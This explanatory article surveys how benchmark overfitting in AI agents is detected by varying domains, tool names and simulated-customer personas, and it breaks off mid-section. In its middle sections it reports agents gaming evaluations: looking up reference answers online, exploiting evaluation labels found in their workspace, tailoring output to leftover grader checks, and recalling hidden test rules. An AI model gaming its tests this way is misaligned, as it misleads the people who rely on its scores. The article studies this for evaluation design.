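# Varying domains, personas and tools to keep AI agents from overfitting to a fixed evaluation rubric

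## How a public rubric gets overfitted, and what a changed test must hold fixed

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling software tools and often exchanging messages with a user. Developers and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Because the tasks and rules are public, developers can study them, train on similar material, or train on the test itself. The score then rises, even if the ability the benchmark was designed to measure does not. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, meaning a fit to one sample that does not carry over to new cases.

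One defence is to change what the tasks look like while keeping them equally hard. A designer can move a customer-service task from a lamp shop to a library, replace a patient simulated customer with an irritable one, or rename the tools, and check whether the agent's score holds. If the score falls, the agent may have relied on familiar details, or the new tasks may have been harder than the designer believed. Most of the effort in this method goes into distinguishing these two explanations.

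A trainer is anyone who adjusts an agent, whether by changing the model's weights, rewriting its prompts or rebuilding the software around it. Each task in Terminal-Bench, for example, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, is a folder with an instruction, a sealed-off computer system for the agent to work in, and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page. The rubric is the set of rules by which a result passes or fails, and the scorer is whatever applies those rules. The scorer in Terminal-Bench is the test script, but elsewhere it may be a person or a second language model. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the scorer accepts.

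A rubric is usually narrower than the rules the agent works under. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, scores each run by comparing the final state of the simulated world with a list of required outcomes. It also includes 210 "red-line" records. The simulation enforces 76 of them as forbidden actions. The other 134 concern conduct, and checking them would require judging the conversation, so they don't affect whether a run passes.

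During a Terminal-Bench run, the agent gets the instruction and the computer system but cannot access the test script. A trainer who has the task folder also has the script, so the test is hidden from the agent but not from that trainer.

### Four routes to an undeserved score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses the term public score exploitation for behaviour that raises a public score through shortcuts without improving performance on a hidden, private evaluation. The paper applies the term to coding agents under pressure from a user, but the same standard applies to trainers, whose gains are undeserved to the extent that they appear only on the public test. Trainers and agents can produce such gains in several ways, and a changed test catches some of them better than others.

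The crudest form of overfitting occurs when the test's own content enters the training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this benchleaking in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, and they demonstrated it in base models, which have not yet been trained for conversation or tool use. They gave a model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep generating after it answered. Some models wrote out further questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers, though none of these had been in the input. They counted only complete matches of question, options and reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling ("examble") in one of the originals. When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked item wrong, the model's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66 and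 its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models they compared. The model could presumably have solved some of those problems without the leak, so the 16.6-point drop in its average is the most that the detected leaks could have contributed. The figure does not include leaks that the probe missed.

Benchmaxxing, as Qin and colleagues define it, is optimising towards a benchmark without training on the test examples themselves. The developer instead generates similar examples, tunes to the answer format, or guesses what a grader rewards. This is harder to condemn because some of it is ordinary teaching. An agent trained on thousands of invented shop conversations may really become better at shop conversations. Guessing at the grader looks less innocent. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a model, Kimi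 K3, that reasons about a grader even when nothing in its prompt mentions one. This company blog post suggests training under many graders, but it documents a habit of reasoning and doesn't measure how many points were gained.

A trainer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the prompts and software around it. *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents*, by Cline, a company that makes software for coding agents, describes the company's own attempt at this. A single prompt started a 17-hour run, with GPT-5.6-Sol as the lead model, to improve Kimi K3's performance inside Cline's software on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kimi K3 scored 88.8%, and the run cost $49.80. The improvements might help on any terminal work, but because the run targeted this benchmark, only tasks from outside it could show whether they do.

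The last route needs no trainer, because the agent finds the answers while it is working. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, and used a language model to help them inspect the logs from four of those benchmarks. Many agents had taken shortcuts, such as searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and looking up the reference answer there. A correct answer found that way gets the same mark as one the agent worked out. In the logs, Kapoor and colleagues also found data leakage in a piece of agent software that gave the model worked examples for TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service test. They had already paid for the runs, but the leakage had invalidated the software's results, so they threw them out.

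The US standards agency NIST cites a finding by Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, that blocking access to Hugging Face lowered models' performance by about 15%. This is only a rough estimate of how much looking up answers helps, because blocking the whole site also removes any honest use of it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the labels for the public evaluation file were in the agent's own workspace, and both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited them on a simple classification task. Finding grading information doesn't always raise an agent's score, however. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a benchmark for building 3D games, reports an agent that found leftovers from another model's earlier evaluation and reworked its solution to suit the checks in them, but scored no better.

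These differences matter when a designer changes the tasks. A memorised answer loses most of its value when the question looks different, and a lookup fails if the new version isn't online. Practice on similar data helps to the extent that the new tasks resemble that data. A prompt tuned to particular tool names keeps working until someone changes the tools.

### The hidden rules that Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled

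The most specific evidence about agents so far concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced on 24 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Moonshot started from Kimi K3, trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on its scores) across hundreds of subject areas, and replaced some of its internal layers. The article lists the new model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

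On 3 November, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a technical report released through R40 Research that has not been peer reviewed. According to a summary by Qin and colleagues, in 23.3% of attempts Kimi K3.1 Pro's output presented grading rules that exist only in Terminal-Bench's hidden tests as part of its instructions. Kimi K3 never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the hidden rule. The summary omits the number of attempts, so the margin of error around 23.3% is unknown.

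Qin and colleagues repeated the probes on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task, in two settings. In the first, the models worked on the tasks, and a judge model looked for any hidden test rule they stated that appeared in neither the task's instructions nor earlier tool output. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one such rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63. If the two models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, a gap that wide would occur less than one time in fifty. In the second setting, the testers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it continued by listing the instructions it had been given. Kimi K3.1 Pro then stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and Kimi K3 on 6 of 66.

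The larger numbers are the weaker evidence, because a model pushed to list its instructions will list something, and some of what it invents will match a hidden test that follows convention. In one example, the task is to harmonise a melody in four parts in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks, but harmony textbooks also give ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. Kimi K3 produced similar matches on six tasks, which gives some idea of how often convention or luck is enough, though a better-informed model might guess right more often. Qin and colleagues call the matches "candidates" because an automatic judge counted them.

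An example from ordinary solving is harder to dismiss. In a task about measuring radioactivity in food, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation and had a physical reason to make it, but decided against it, citing a prohibition in its instructions. The instructions contain no such prohibition, and a check of the earlier tool output found no source for one. The value it submitted fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

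The edited task file is stronger evidence still, if the summary of it is right. An agent that had worked out a rule from general knowledge should drop it when the instructions contradict it, and this one did not. Moonshot built the newer model on the older one, so the rule most likely entered during the training between them. It is less clear whether that training included the tests themselves or only very similar tasks. Qin and colleagues treat the recall as a sign of benchleaking, but say the evidence from this later stage of training still centres on benchmaxxing. The 23.3% figure also can't be converted into points, because an agent can recite a hidden rule and still fail the task, or recite one it would have satisfied anyway.

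### Surface, structure and the terms of a score drop

Contradicting a remembered rule is a good way to expose an agent that relies on memory, and the MaxxBench coding tasks work on a related principle. But contradicting the rule also changes what the agent has to do. To find out whether a score reflects ability, a designer wants to keep the work the same and change its appearance.

To decide what a changed test must hold fixed, we can separate its structural features from its surface features. Structural features determine what an agent must work out or do: the rules, the facts supplied, and the number of steps that depend on one another. Surface features can change without changing any of that. Educational testing has a similar pair of terms, usually credited to the psychologist Sidney Irvine. In automatic item generation, where a program produces exam questions from templates, radicals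 are the features that drive a question's difficulty, and incidentals are the features that can vary without affecting it. In a word problem about two trains, the number of operations is a radical, and the town names are meant to be incidentals, though they might turn out to affect difficulty.

The distinction between radicals and incidentals does not quite match the one between structure and surface. Whether a feature is radical or incidental depends on its effect on difficulty, which only data from people sitting the test can establish. Structure and surface are defined by the task's content, so a designer can tell them apart by reading the task. A surface feature can therefore also be a radical. Replacing the trains with electrical currents leaves the arithmetic the same, but a pupil who has never learned about currents may get stuck. Difficulty depends on who is solving the task, so a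 change may make it harder for one group without affecting another.

So when an agent passes fewer of the changed tasks (the variants) than of the originals, the gap has three parts:

**observed drop = overfitting + change in difficulty + chance**

The terms can be made exact. Suppose that the agent, had it never had any exposure to the public test, would pass a share *a* of the original tasks in the long run, and that exposure adds *g* to this. On the variants the corresponding quantities are *a′* and *g′*. The long-run pass rates are then *a + g* and *a′ + g′*, and

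observed drop = (*g* − *g′*) + (*a* − *a′*) + chance,

where the last term covers the luck of a finite number of attempts. With these definitions the equation is true by arithmetic. The trouble is that an experiment yields only the left-hand side. Nobody can observe *a*, the score of an agent identical in every way except that it never met the test.

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 original tasks and 68 of 100 variants, with one attempt at each. Overfitting could account for the whole 12-point drop. The variants could also be 12 points harder, with no overfitting, or 8 points easier, hiding 20 points of overfitting. Chance alone could explain much of the drop. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the drop is √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100), or about 6 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 24 points. Finding no drop would be no more conclusive, because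 easier variants can exactly offset the effect of overfitting.

Running more attempts shrinks the chance term but not the other two. To separate those, the designer needs an outside estimate of *a* − *a′*, usually from a reference group of people or models that cannot have been fitted to the originals. If the group finds the variants no harder than the originals, the case for overfitting is stronger, provided that what is equally hard for the group is also equally hard for the agent.

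The overfitting term, *g* − *g′*, measures only the part of the advantage that the change of appearance removes, and some of the advantage may survive. If Kimi K3.1 Pro recognised a familiar task under new names, a hidden rule it remembered would still be correct and would still help. If the rule were reversed, as in the edited file, the same memory would do harm, *g′* would turn negative and the drop would grow. An agent that exploits a gap in the rubric itself keeps its whole advantage in both versions of the test, so the drop does not reflect it.

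### The lamp task

Suppose a customer who bought a red lamp asks the shop to exchange it for a blue one, or to refund her if blue is out of stock. The shop allows exchanges within 30 days. The agent has four tools: `get_order`, `get_stock`, `exchange_item` and `refund_item`. The order is 12 days old and there are no blue lamps left, so the right outcome is a refund. After the conversation, the scorer checks the final state of the shop's database and whether the agent told the customer the outcome.

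An agent that works through the task looks up the order, sees that it falls within the 30 days, checks the stock of blue lamps, issues the refund and tells the customer. An agent that remembered the task from training could call `refund_item` as soon as it had the order number, tell the customer, and pass, because the scorer checks only how the run ended and not whether the agent checked the stock. If every task of this type ended in a refund, an agent that always refunds would pass both the originals and the variants. The lamp task therefore needs a second version in which blue is in stock and the exchange is correct, and any set of variants must keep the same mix of refund and exchange tasks.

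| Held fixed | In the lamp task |
|---|---|
| Facts supplied | The customer gives the order number and both wishes; the tools return the date of the order and the stock |
| Rules | For an order no more than 30 days old: exchange if the colour is in stock, refund if it is not |
| Decisions | Is the order recent enough? Is there a blue lamp? |
| Dependent steps | The order identifies the lamp, the lamp is needed for the stock query, the stock decides the action, the action decides the message |
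| Scoring | A refund on this order, no exchange, no other change to the database, and a customer who knows the outcome |

Small mistakes in writing a variant break these conditions. If the customer mentions that she bought the item 12 days ago, the agent has one fewer fact to find. If the order is 29 days old, the correct answer is the same, but an agent that miscounts by two days now gets it wrong. A date past the limit creates a different task, since the written rule does not cover what the shop owes a customer on day 31. A tool that returns the order and the stock together removes a step.

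Scoring is the easiest of the five to change without noticing. In *BABA-Bench*, a required outcome can have several acceptable end states. A designer who carries over only the most obvious one makes the variant harder without changing anything the agent reads. The message to the customer in the lamp task poses a similar problem. A scorer that searches for the word "refund" will reject a correct message in a variant where a library waives a fee.

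Besides the scoring, a changed test must hold fixed how tightly the limits on a run constrain the agent. Terminal-Bench 4.0 reset its limits on time, processing power and memory, and its maintainers report fewer timeouts and errors than under version 3.0. An agent that runs out of time fails regardless of its ability, so a variant with longer tool output or a more talkative customer needs limits that are no more restrictive in practice than the original's.

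Everything else can change. The lamp can become a library book or a hotel room, the customer can be curt or long-winded, and `get_stock` can have a different name and argument format. Names, prices and the wording of the rule can vary too. If every state, move and goal in the new version still has exactly one counterpart in the old, the two tasks are isomorphic, meaning that a correct solution to one translates step by step into a correct solution to the other. One version may still be harder for a model, because its training data contains more about shops than about interlibrary loans.

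## Changing the subject domain

A designer can move a task into another subject by a small step or a large one, and the larger the step, the less the designer can guarantee about the result. The smallest step keeps the task and replaces its names and cover story according to a fixed mapping. A larger one is to write a partner task in another field that needs the same reasoning but different facts. The largest is to collect entirely new tasks from other fields, using the process that produced the originals. (Changing only the numbers in a template, as GSM-Symbolic does for school mathematics, leaves the subject where it was.)

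### Turning the lamp into a library loan

To turn the lamp task into a library task, the designer lists everything the task refers to and gives each item exactly one counterpart. The order becomes a loan, for which this library charges a fee. The red lamp becomes a standard-print copy of a novel, and the blue lamp becomes a large-print copy. An exchange becomes a swap, and a refund becomes a waiver of the fee. The tools become `get_loan`, `get_copies`, `swap_copy` and `waive_fee`, with the same arguments and output layout as before.

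Next the designer rewrites the rule using only these counterparts: for a loan no more than 30 days old, swap the copy for a large-print one if available, and otherwise waive the fee. The loan is 12 days old and no large-print copy is available, so the fee should be waived.

The last step is for the designer to replay known solutions, including wrong ones and shortcuts, against the translated scorer. It should accept the correct solution, which looks up the loan, checks its age, checks the copies, waives the fee and tells the reader. It should also accept waiving the fee without checking the copies, because the shop's scorer accepted a refund without a stock check. If it rejects that shortcut, the variant is stricter than the original, and an agent that guesses will lose points for a reason unrelated to the change of subject.

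A small addition for the sake of realism can break the mapping:

| | Lamp shop | Library, task preserved | Library, rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock query returns | blue: 0 | large print: 0 | large print: 1, on hold |
| Agent must know | 0 means none | 0 means none | A copy on hold is promised to someone else |
| Right action | Refund | Waive the fee | Waive the fee |

The third version looks more like a real library, but the agent now needs a rule that the written policy doesn't contain. If it takes "1" at face value and tries to swap the copy, it fails a step that the lamp task never had. A designer who compares only the correct answers will miss this difference, because the correct answer hasn't changed.

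A complete mapping guarantees that the two tasks have the same structure, but the new words can have different associations. In a shop, 30 days sounds like a returns period, while in a library it sounds like the length of a loan, after which the book is overdue. A sensible librarian with no large-print copy might also offer to reserve one, and an agent that does this but takes no action on the fee will fail. The designer can check for these problems by showing the variant, without the policy, to someone who knows libraries and asking what they would do.

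### Mystery Blocksworld

Researchers have studied this kind of renaming longest in Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. The solver may hold only one block at a time and may lift a block only if nothing is on top of it (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026). Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with different words for the actions and the state of the blocks. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark built around such planning puzzles, reports that GPT-4 fell short on most of its Blocksworld tests even with the original words.

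Changing the names in a problem makes no difference to a conventional planning program. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 instances of Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, in about a quarter of a second each. OpenAI's o1-preview, given one worked example, solved 247. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld instances and 52.8% of the disguised ones, of which earlier models had solved only a few percent.

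The gap has since narrowed considerably for the strongest models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) replaced all names with random strings in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, and generated 45 new tasks per domain. A later version of the paper adds models from 2026. The table shows the number of tasks solved.

| Model | All 360 tasks, ordinary names | All 360 tasks, random strings | Blocksworld (45), ordinary names | Blocksworld (45), random strings |
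|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6% of its successes and GPT-5 about 26%.

Because the tasks were new, remembered solutions are an unlikely cause of these losses. Most of the drop probably came from the renamed tasks being harder, since a name like `drive` helps a model work out what the action does. If GPT-5 had lost a quarter of its passes on a renamed public test, a designer could easily have blamed memorisation. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) similarly takes the collapse of models' direct planning on 100 renamed Blocksworld tasks to suggest some memorisation. That may be partly right, because Blocksworld is decades old and a model can learn a strategy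 for the whole puzzle without having seen a particular instance. But the collapse alone can't distinguish memorisation from reliance on familiar words.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tests the same 40 Blocksworld instances with none, half or all of their names replaced by meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, produced valid plans for 67.5% of the instances with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. Renaming did not change the length of the shortest solution to each instance, and a program checked every plan by simulating it. With 40 instances, the 95% intervals for the original and fully renamed versions are wide (52 to 80% and 26 to 55%), but the comparison is stronger than their overlap suggests because every level used the same instances.

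The choice of new words also affects how hard a task is. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of their Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with words chosen to mislead it. A symbolic solver had confirmed that every renamed task was still solvable. The model could mostly work out what the words stood for when that was all it was asked to do. It seems to have had trouble keeping track of the translation while planning, and the original task doesn't require any translation. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) also separates "deceptive" from non-specific versions of Mystery Blocksworld. A test that mixes the two will combine tasks of different difficulty.

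Random strings do not always disguise a domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, though it never recognised the other four domains. Corrêa and colleagues say that recognition may have helped, but the totals suggest that it did not help much. The number of solved tasks fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains the model recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition would matter more for an agent that also remembered the answers.

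The size of the score drop also depends on how the agent works. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, models that translated the task into a formal language for a solver were robust to renaming. But in Obadinma and Zhu's tests, a method of this kind solved half as many Blocksworld problems when random words replaced the names.

Random strings are therefore a poor default for testing overfitting. Ordinary words from another familiar subject preserve more of the help that meaningful names give, and testing several mappings of the same task shows whether one unlucky set of words caused the drop. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice of words by recasting Blocksworld as a formally equivalent problem about paths in a graph. This is useful for studying planning, but few customer-service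 tasks could be usefully recast this way. Renaming can also make an unchanged run limit more restrictive. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### Matched pairs in two fields

Unlike renaming, a matched pair changes the facts of the task, so a solver needs different knowledge for each half but should reason in the same way. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) contains 144 such pairs from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. These are short science questions rather than agent tasks, but they are a good test of the method because each step of their construction is public.

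Under their definition, the two problems must come from different fields, have the same type of structure (such as a conservation law or a chain of unit conversions), and share no domain knowledge. Replacing each piece of knowledge in one solution with its counterpart must also yield the solution to the other problem.

Abdaljalil and colleagues took source problems from public science tests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate up to three partner problems for each, which gave 429 candidate pairs. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3) then rated every pair from 1 to 5 on four criteria: same reasoning, separate knowledge, equal difficulty, and completeness of each problem. Of these pairs, 217 met the required minimum of 3.5 from every judge on every criterion, and balancing the fields reduced them to 144.

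The difficulty check therefore consists of asking a judge whether the problems are "equally challenging at undergraduate level". The answer is an opinion about undergraduates, and it gives little evidence of whether a given model knows the gas laws better than the chemistry of weak acids. Even isomorphic puzzles can differ a lot in difficulty for people. Two annotators with doctorates rated 50 candidates on the same criteria. On the 42 where they agreed, they accepted 16 of the 17 pairs that the judges had accepted. That is encouraging, but such a small sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 73% to 99%, and the annotators' ratings are also opinions.

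One published pair of problems passed the ratings even though the two require different steps. In the source problem, water flows through a pipe at 18 m/s where the diameter is 2 cm, and the solver must find its speed where the diameter is 3 cm. Speed depends on the area, so the solver has to square the diameters, which gives 8 m/s. The partner problem is about gas passing through a membrane and gives the areas directly. A solver who forgets to square the diameters gets 12 m/s on the first problem, which is one of the answer options, but still gets the second problem right.

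Another pair asks for the probability that a sample mean falls within a given range, first for oxygen intake and then for the concentration of a salt solution. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both. This is correct for the first, but the figures in the second give about 0.878, so a correct solution would be marked wrong. Both halves also rely on the same statistical theorem, so they don't require separate knowledge. The judges' form had a field for whether the answer seemed correct, but the acceptance rule used only the four ratings. Two examples are too few to estimate how common such faults are among the 144 pairs, but they show that a designer should solve both halves independently and compare the working line by line.

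Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to compare five models that reason at length with standard counterparts, two of which were the same model with its reasoning switched off. In 69 instances, the reasoning version solved at least one problem in a pair that the standard version failed. In 63 of these (91.3%), it gained on only one half of the pair. They take this as evidence that longer reasoning mainly helps models retrieve knowledge, arguing that an improved reasoning procedure should have helped on both halves.

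The percentage deserves less weight than they give it, because gains were rare. If the gains had been distributed at random among the 288 problems, about two pairs would have shown gains on both halves, compared with the six that did. Chance alone would therefore produce a similarly large share of one-sided gains. Switching reasoning on or off changed overall accuracy by less than 5 points. One reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 36.8% against 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini, although o3-mini led by 19 points on another science test.

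Gains on the source problem alone outnumbered gains on the partner alone by 41 to 22 (p = 0.023), a side finding that is more useful for a test of overfitting than the main result. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that the source problems may be slightly harder. The imbalance comes mostly from two of the five comparisons, so it is only a hint. Still, if the partners are easier, they could hide a model's memorisation of the source problems, which are public.

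### New tasks from other fields

In the third procedure, the designer keeps the format, the selection rules and the scoring, and collects new tasks from other fields without matching them individually to the old ones. A new task may therefore be harder or easier than an old one. At best the two sets are equally hard on average, and different software, documents or running times can prevent even that.

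CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published research paper, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) first repaired the benchmark's hardest level. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts to the answer in 20, with four tasks in both groups. The repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks from computer science, social science and medicine.

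They then built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution") to see whether high scores would carry over to other disciplines. They started with 30 candidate tasks written at the same time as the originals. After inspecting agents' logs, they removed 12, edited 8 and added 6, which left 24. After a second inspection, they removed 5 more and regraded 1. Of the final 19 tasks, 10 are from engineering, 5 from physics, 2 from economics and 2 from computer science, which the original benchmark already covered.

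Nadgir and colleagues ran the same 12 agents on v1.1 and on the new disciplines. All used Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and different settings for reasoning effort and helper agents. Scores ranged from 84.6% to 97.4% on v1.1 and from 84.2% to 100% on the new disciplines, while the average fell from 94.0% to 90.8%. Four agents did better on the new tasks and eight did worse, one of them by a tenth of a point. The largest fall was 13 points, for GPT-5.4 with up to nine helpers, and the largest rise was 7.5 points, for GPT-5.1.

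These scores rule out a collapse, since an agent that had only memorized answers to the original 39 tasks could not pass nine out of ten new ones in other disciplines. A moderate loss is still possible, because each of the 19 new tasks is worth more than 5 percentage points. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort passed 38 of 39 tasks on v1.1 and 17 of 19 on the new set, a drop of 8 points. Combining the published confidence intervals for the two scores gives a 95% interval for the change from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 29. An agent whose long-run pass rate had fallen to 80% would still pass at least 17 of 19 tasks about one time in four. Averaging over 12 agents helps less than it seems to, since they all come from one family of models and faced the same 19 tasks.

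Nadgir and colleagues describe the top five agents as statistically indistinguishable on the new set. Their test compares agents with one another, not scores on the old set with scores on the new one. With 19 tasks, agents up to 28.8 points apart would count as indistinguishable. To show that no important loss occurred between the sets, they would need an equivalence test with the largest tolerable loss fixed in advance, and 19 tasks are too few to rule out all but small losses.

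The way they chose the final tasks may also have raised the scores. They removed the last five tasks after inspecting failures in 12 Codex CLI runs, apparently the same runs whose scores they report. The removed tasks may well have been faulty, but discarding tasks that agents failed can only help the agents. An agent that passed 17 of the final 19 tasks could have passed anywhere from 17 to 22 of the earlier 24, or 71% to 92%, leaving aside the regraded task. A designer can avoid this problem by using one group of agents to find faulty tasks and another to produce the scores.

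Some kinds of overfitting would survive this change of field. The new tasks have the same format as the old ones, so an agent whose prompts or software had been tuned to that format would still benefit. The agents also had full access to the web, where they could look for a paper's published results. Run limits complicate the results further, because one of the new tasks takes around 50 minutes to run and Nadgir and colleagues give a limit of 45 minutes per task for Codex CLI. Two agents passed all 19 tasks, so the limit evidently didn't make that task impossible, but it could have made a slower agent fail it.

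## Changing the simulated user's persona

Moving the lamp task to a library changes what the customer wants but not how she asks for it. In many customer-service benchmarks, a second language model plays the customer, so a designer can make her curt or irritable by editing a few lines of that model's prompt. But this edit can easily change the task as well.

Before a conversation starts, the model playing the customer receives a goal, some private facts and a persona, meaning the manner and traits it should adopt. The agent is not given any of these. The customer model writes an opening message, and the agent replies, using its tools if needed. The customer model then reads the conversation so far before writing each new message, until it ends the conversation or reaches a turn limit. In the lamp task, the customer model's prompt would contain the order number, the customer's two wishes and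 perhaps an instruction to be polite, but not the order date or the stock.

Much of the research on simulated customers uses tau-bench, which has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks according to *CAST* (2026). Each task has an instruction describing the customer's goal and a persona giving their identity, history and preferences, such as frequent-flyer status, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Changing the persona could change the right answer, because an airline might, for example, waive a fee for frequent flyers.

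A designer has to separate the simulated customer's manner (tone, length and politeness) from what the customer discloses, when, and how precisely. Only manner is plausibly a surface feature, because the disclosures determine what the agent has to ask and infer.

### Five versions of the lamp customer

| Customer | Opening message | Same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Polite (original) | "Hello! I bought a red lamp, order 4471, and I'd love a blue one instead. If blue is sold out, could I have a refund?" | – |
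| Curt | "Order 4471. Swap red lamp for blue. None left, refund." | Yes |
| Angry | "I'm sick of this hideous red lamp. Order 4471. Send me a blue one, and if you can't even manage that, I want my money back!" | Yes |
| Hesitant | "Um, it's order 4471, the red lamp? I think I'd rather have blue. Or a refund, I suppose, if there aren't any." | Yes |
| Vague | "The lamp I got isn't right. Can you sort it out?" | No |

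With the vague customer, the agent has to ask for the order number, find out what is wrong with the lamp, and learn what she would accept if blue is unavailable. Asking good questions is a useful skill, but the original task didn't require it. A designer who only wants the customer to sound vague can use the hesitant customer, who sounds nearly as unsure but still supplies every fact.

The angry version is harder to keep consistent because the model playing the customer writes new messages in every run. When told to be angry, it may write that the customer no longer cares about blue and just wants her money back. Nobody would notice this in the version of the task where blue is out of stock, since a refund is correct anyway. But if blue is in stock, the scoring requires an exchange, so an agent that gives her the refund she asked for will fail. The model may also invent earlier complaints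 that the agent then tries to find, or end the conversation before the agent has issued the refund.

### Fixing what the customer discloses

To prevent this, the designer can list every fact the customer knows and when to disclose it before writing any persona. The lamp customer gives the order number and both wishes in her first message. If the agent asks when she bought the lamp, she tells it to check the order. She knows nothing else relevant, and the prompt should tell the model playing her not to add anything.

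Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, describe a much more elaborate version of such a list. Each item a simulated user might reveal to a companion chatbot sits behind one of five gates, which the chatbot opens by its behaviour. A surface fact may come out when the chatbot asks a relevant question, while a deep vulnerability requires several exchanges of careful listening. If the chatbot lectures the user, the state falls back by one gate. The conditions for a shop customer can be simpler, but they should also belong to the task and stay the same whatever the customer's mood.

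The persona prompt should describe only the customer's manner. A stricter design uses two model calls, one to select which facts the customer may disclose next and one to phrase them in an angry or curt style. The second call can still drop a fact, but it has less opportunity to change the customer's plans.

Then the designer reads the transcripts, or has a judge model read them, and marks where each fact first appears. The simulated user can change the task's difficulty by omitting a fact, inventing one or giving one too early. The agent has to ask for a missing fact, can be misled by an invented one, and doesn't need to ask for one that comes early.

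It is uncertain how well automatic checks catch such faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games. They planted faults by altering the simulated user's setup in ten ways, such as moving later requirements into the opening messages, removing constraints, or telling the user to approve broken work, and compared each altered replay with an unaltered one of the same session. Three existing sets of checks detected six, five and six of the ten faults, even though a fault counted as detected if only one measure in the set fell reliably. The combined scores were actually higher for the simulated users that accepted broken work. A new set of checks by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because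 they designed it with these gaps in mind.

One of their planted faults was a persona swap, which gave the user a contrasting writing style and kept the goal and requirements. They count this as a fault because they want to reproduce a particular person, but a variant meant to change only the user's manner should do exactly this. A designer who uses a general realism score may therefore reject good variants. It is safer to check only the facts, and to test the checker first by planting a few leaks and omissions.

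The same model, with the same settings, should play the customer in both the original and the variant. When Liu and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model, GPT-5.1, to play the user, every score went up, but the ranking of 12 chatbots barely changed. Comparing only how agents rank under the old and new customers can therefore miss such a shift. A test of overfitting compares score levels, so the shift would exaggerate or hide the observed drop.

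### How much each trait costs

In *ECom-Bench*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied a customer's traits separately and in combination. The benchmark has 53 customer-support tasks about home appliances and furniture. For this experiment they picked 20 tasks that persona settings affected strongly, and combined two emotional states, two levels of patience and two communication styles into eight customers. Qwen-Max played the customers, and the agent was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is far behind current ones.

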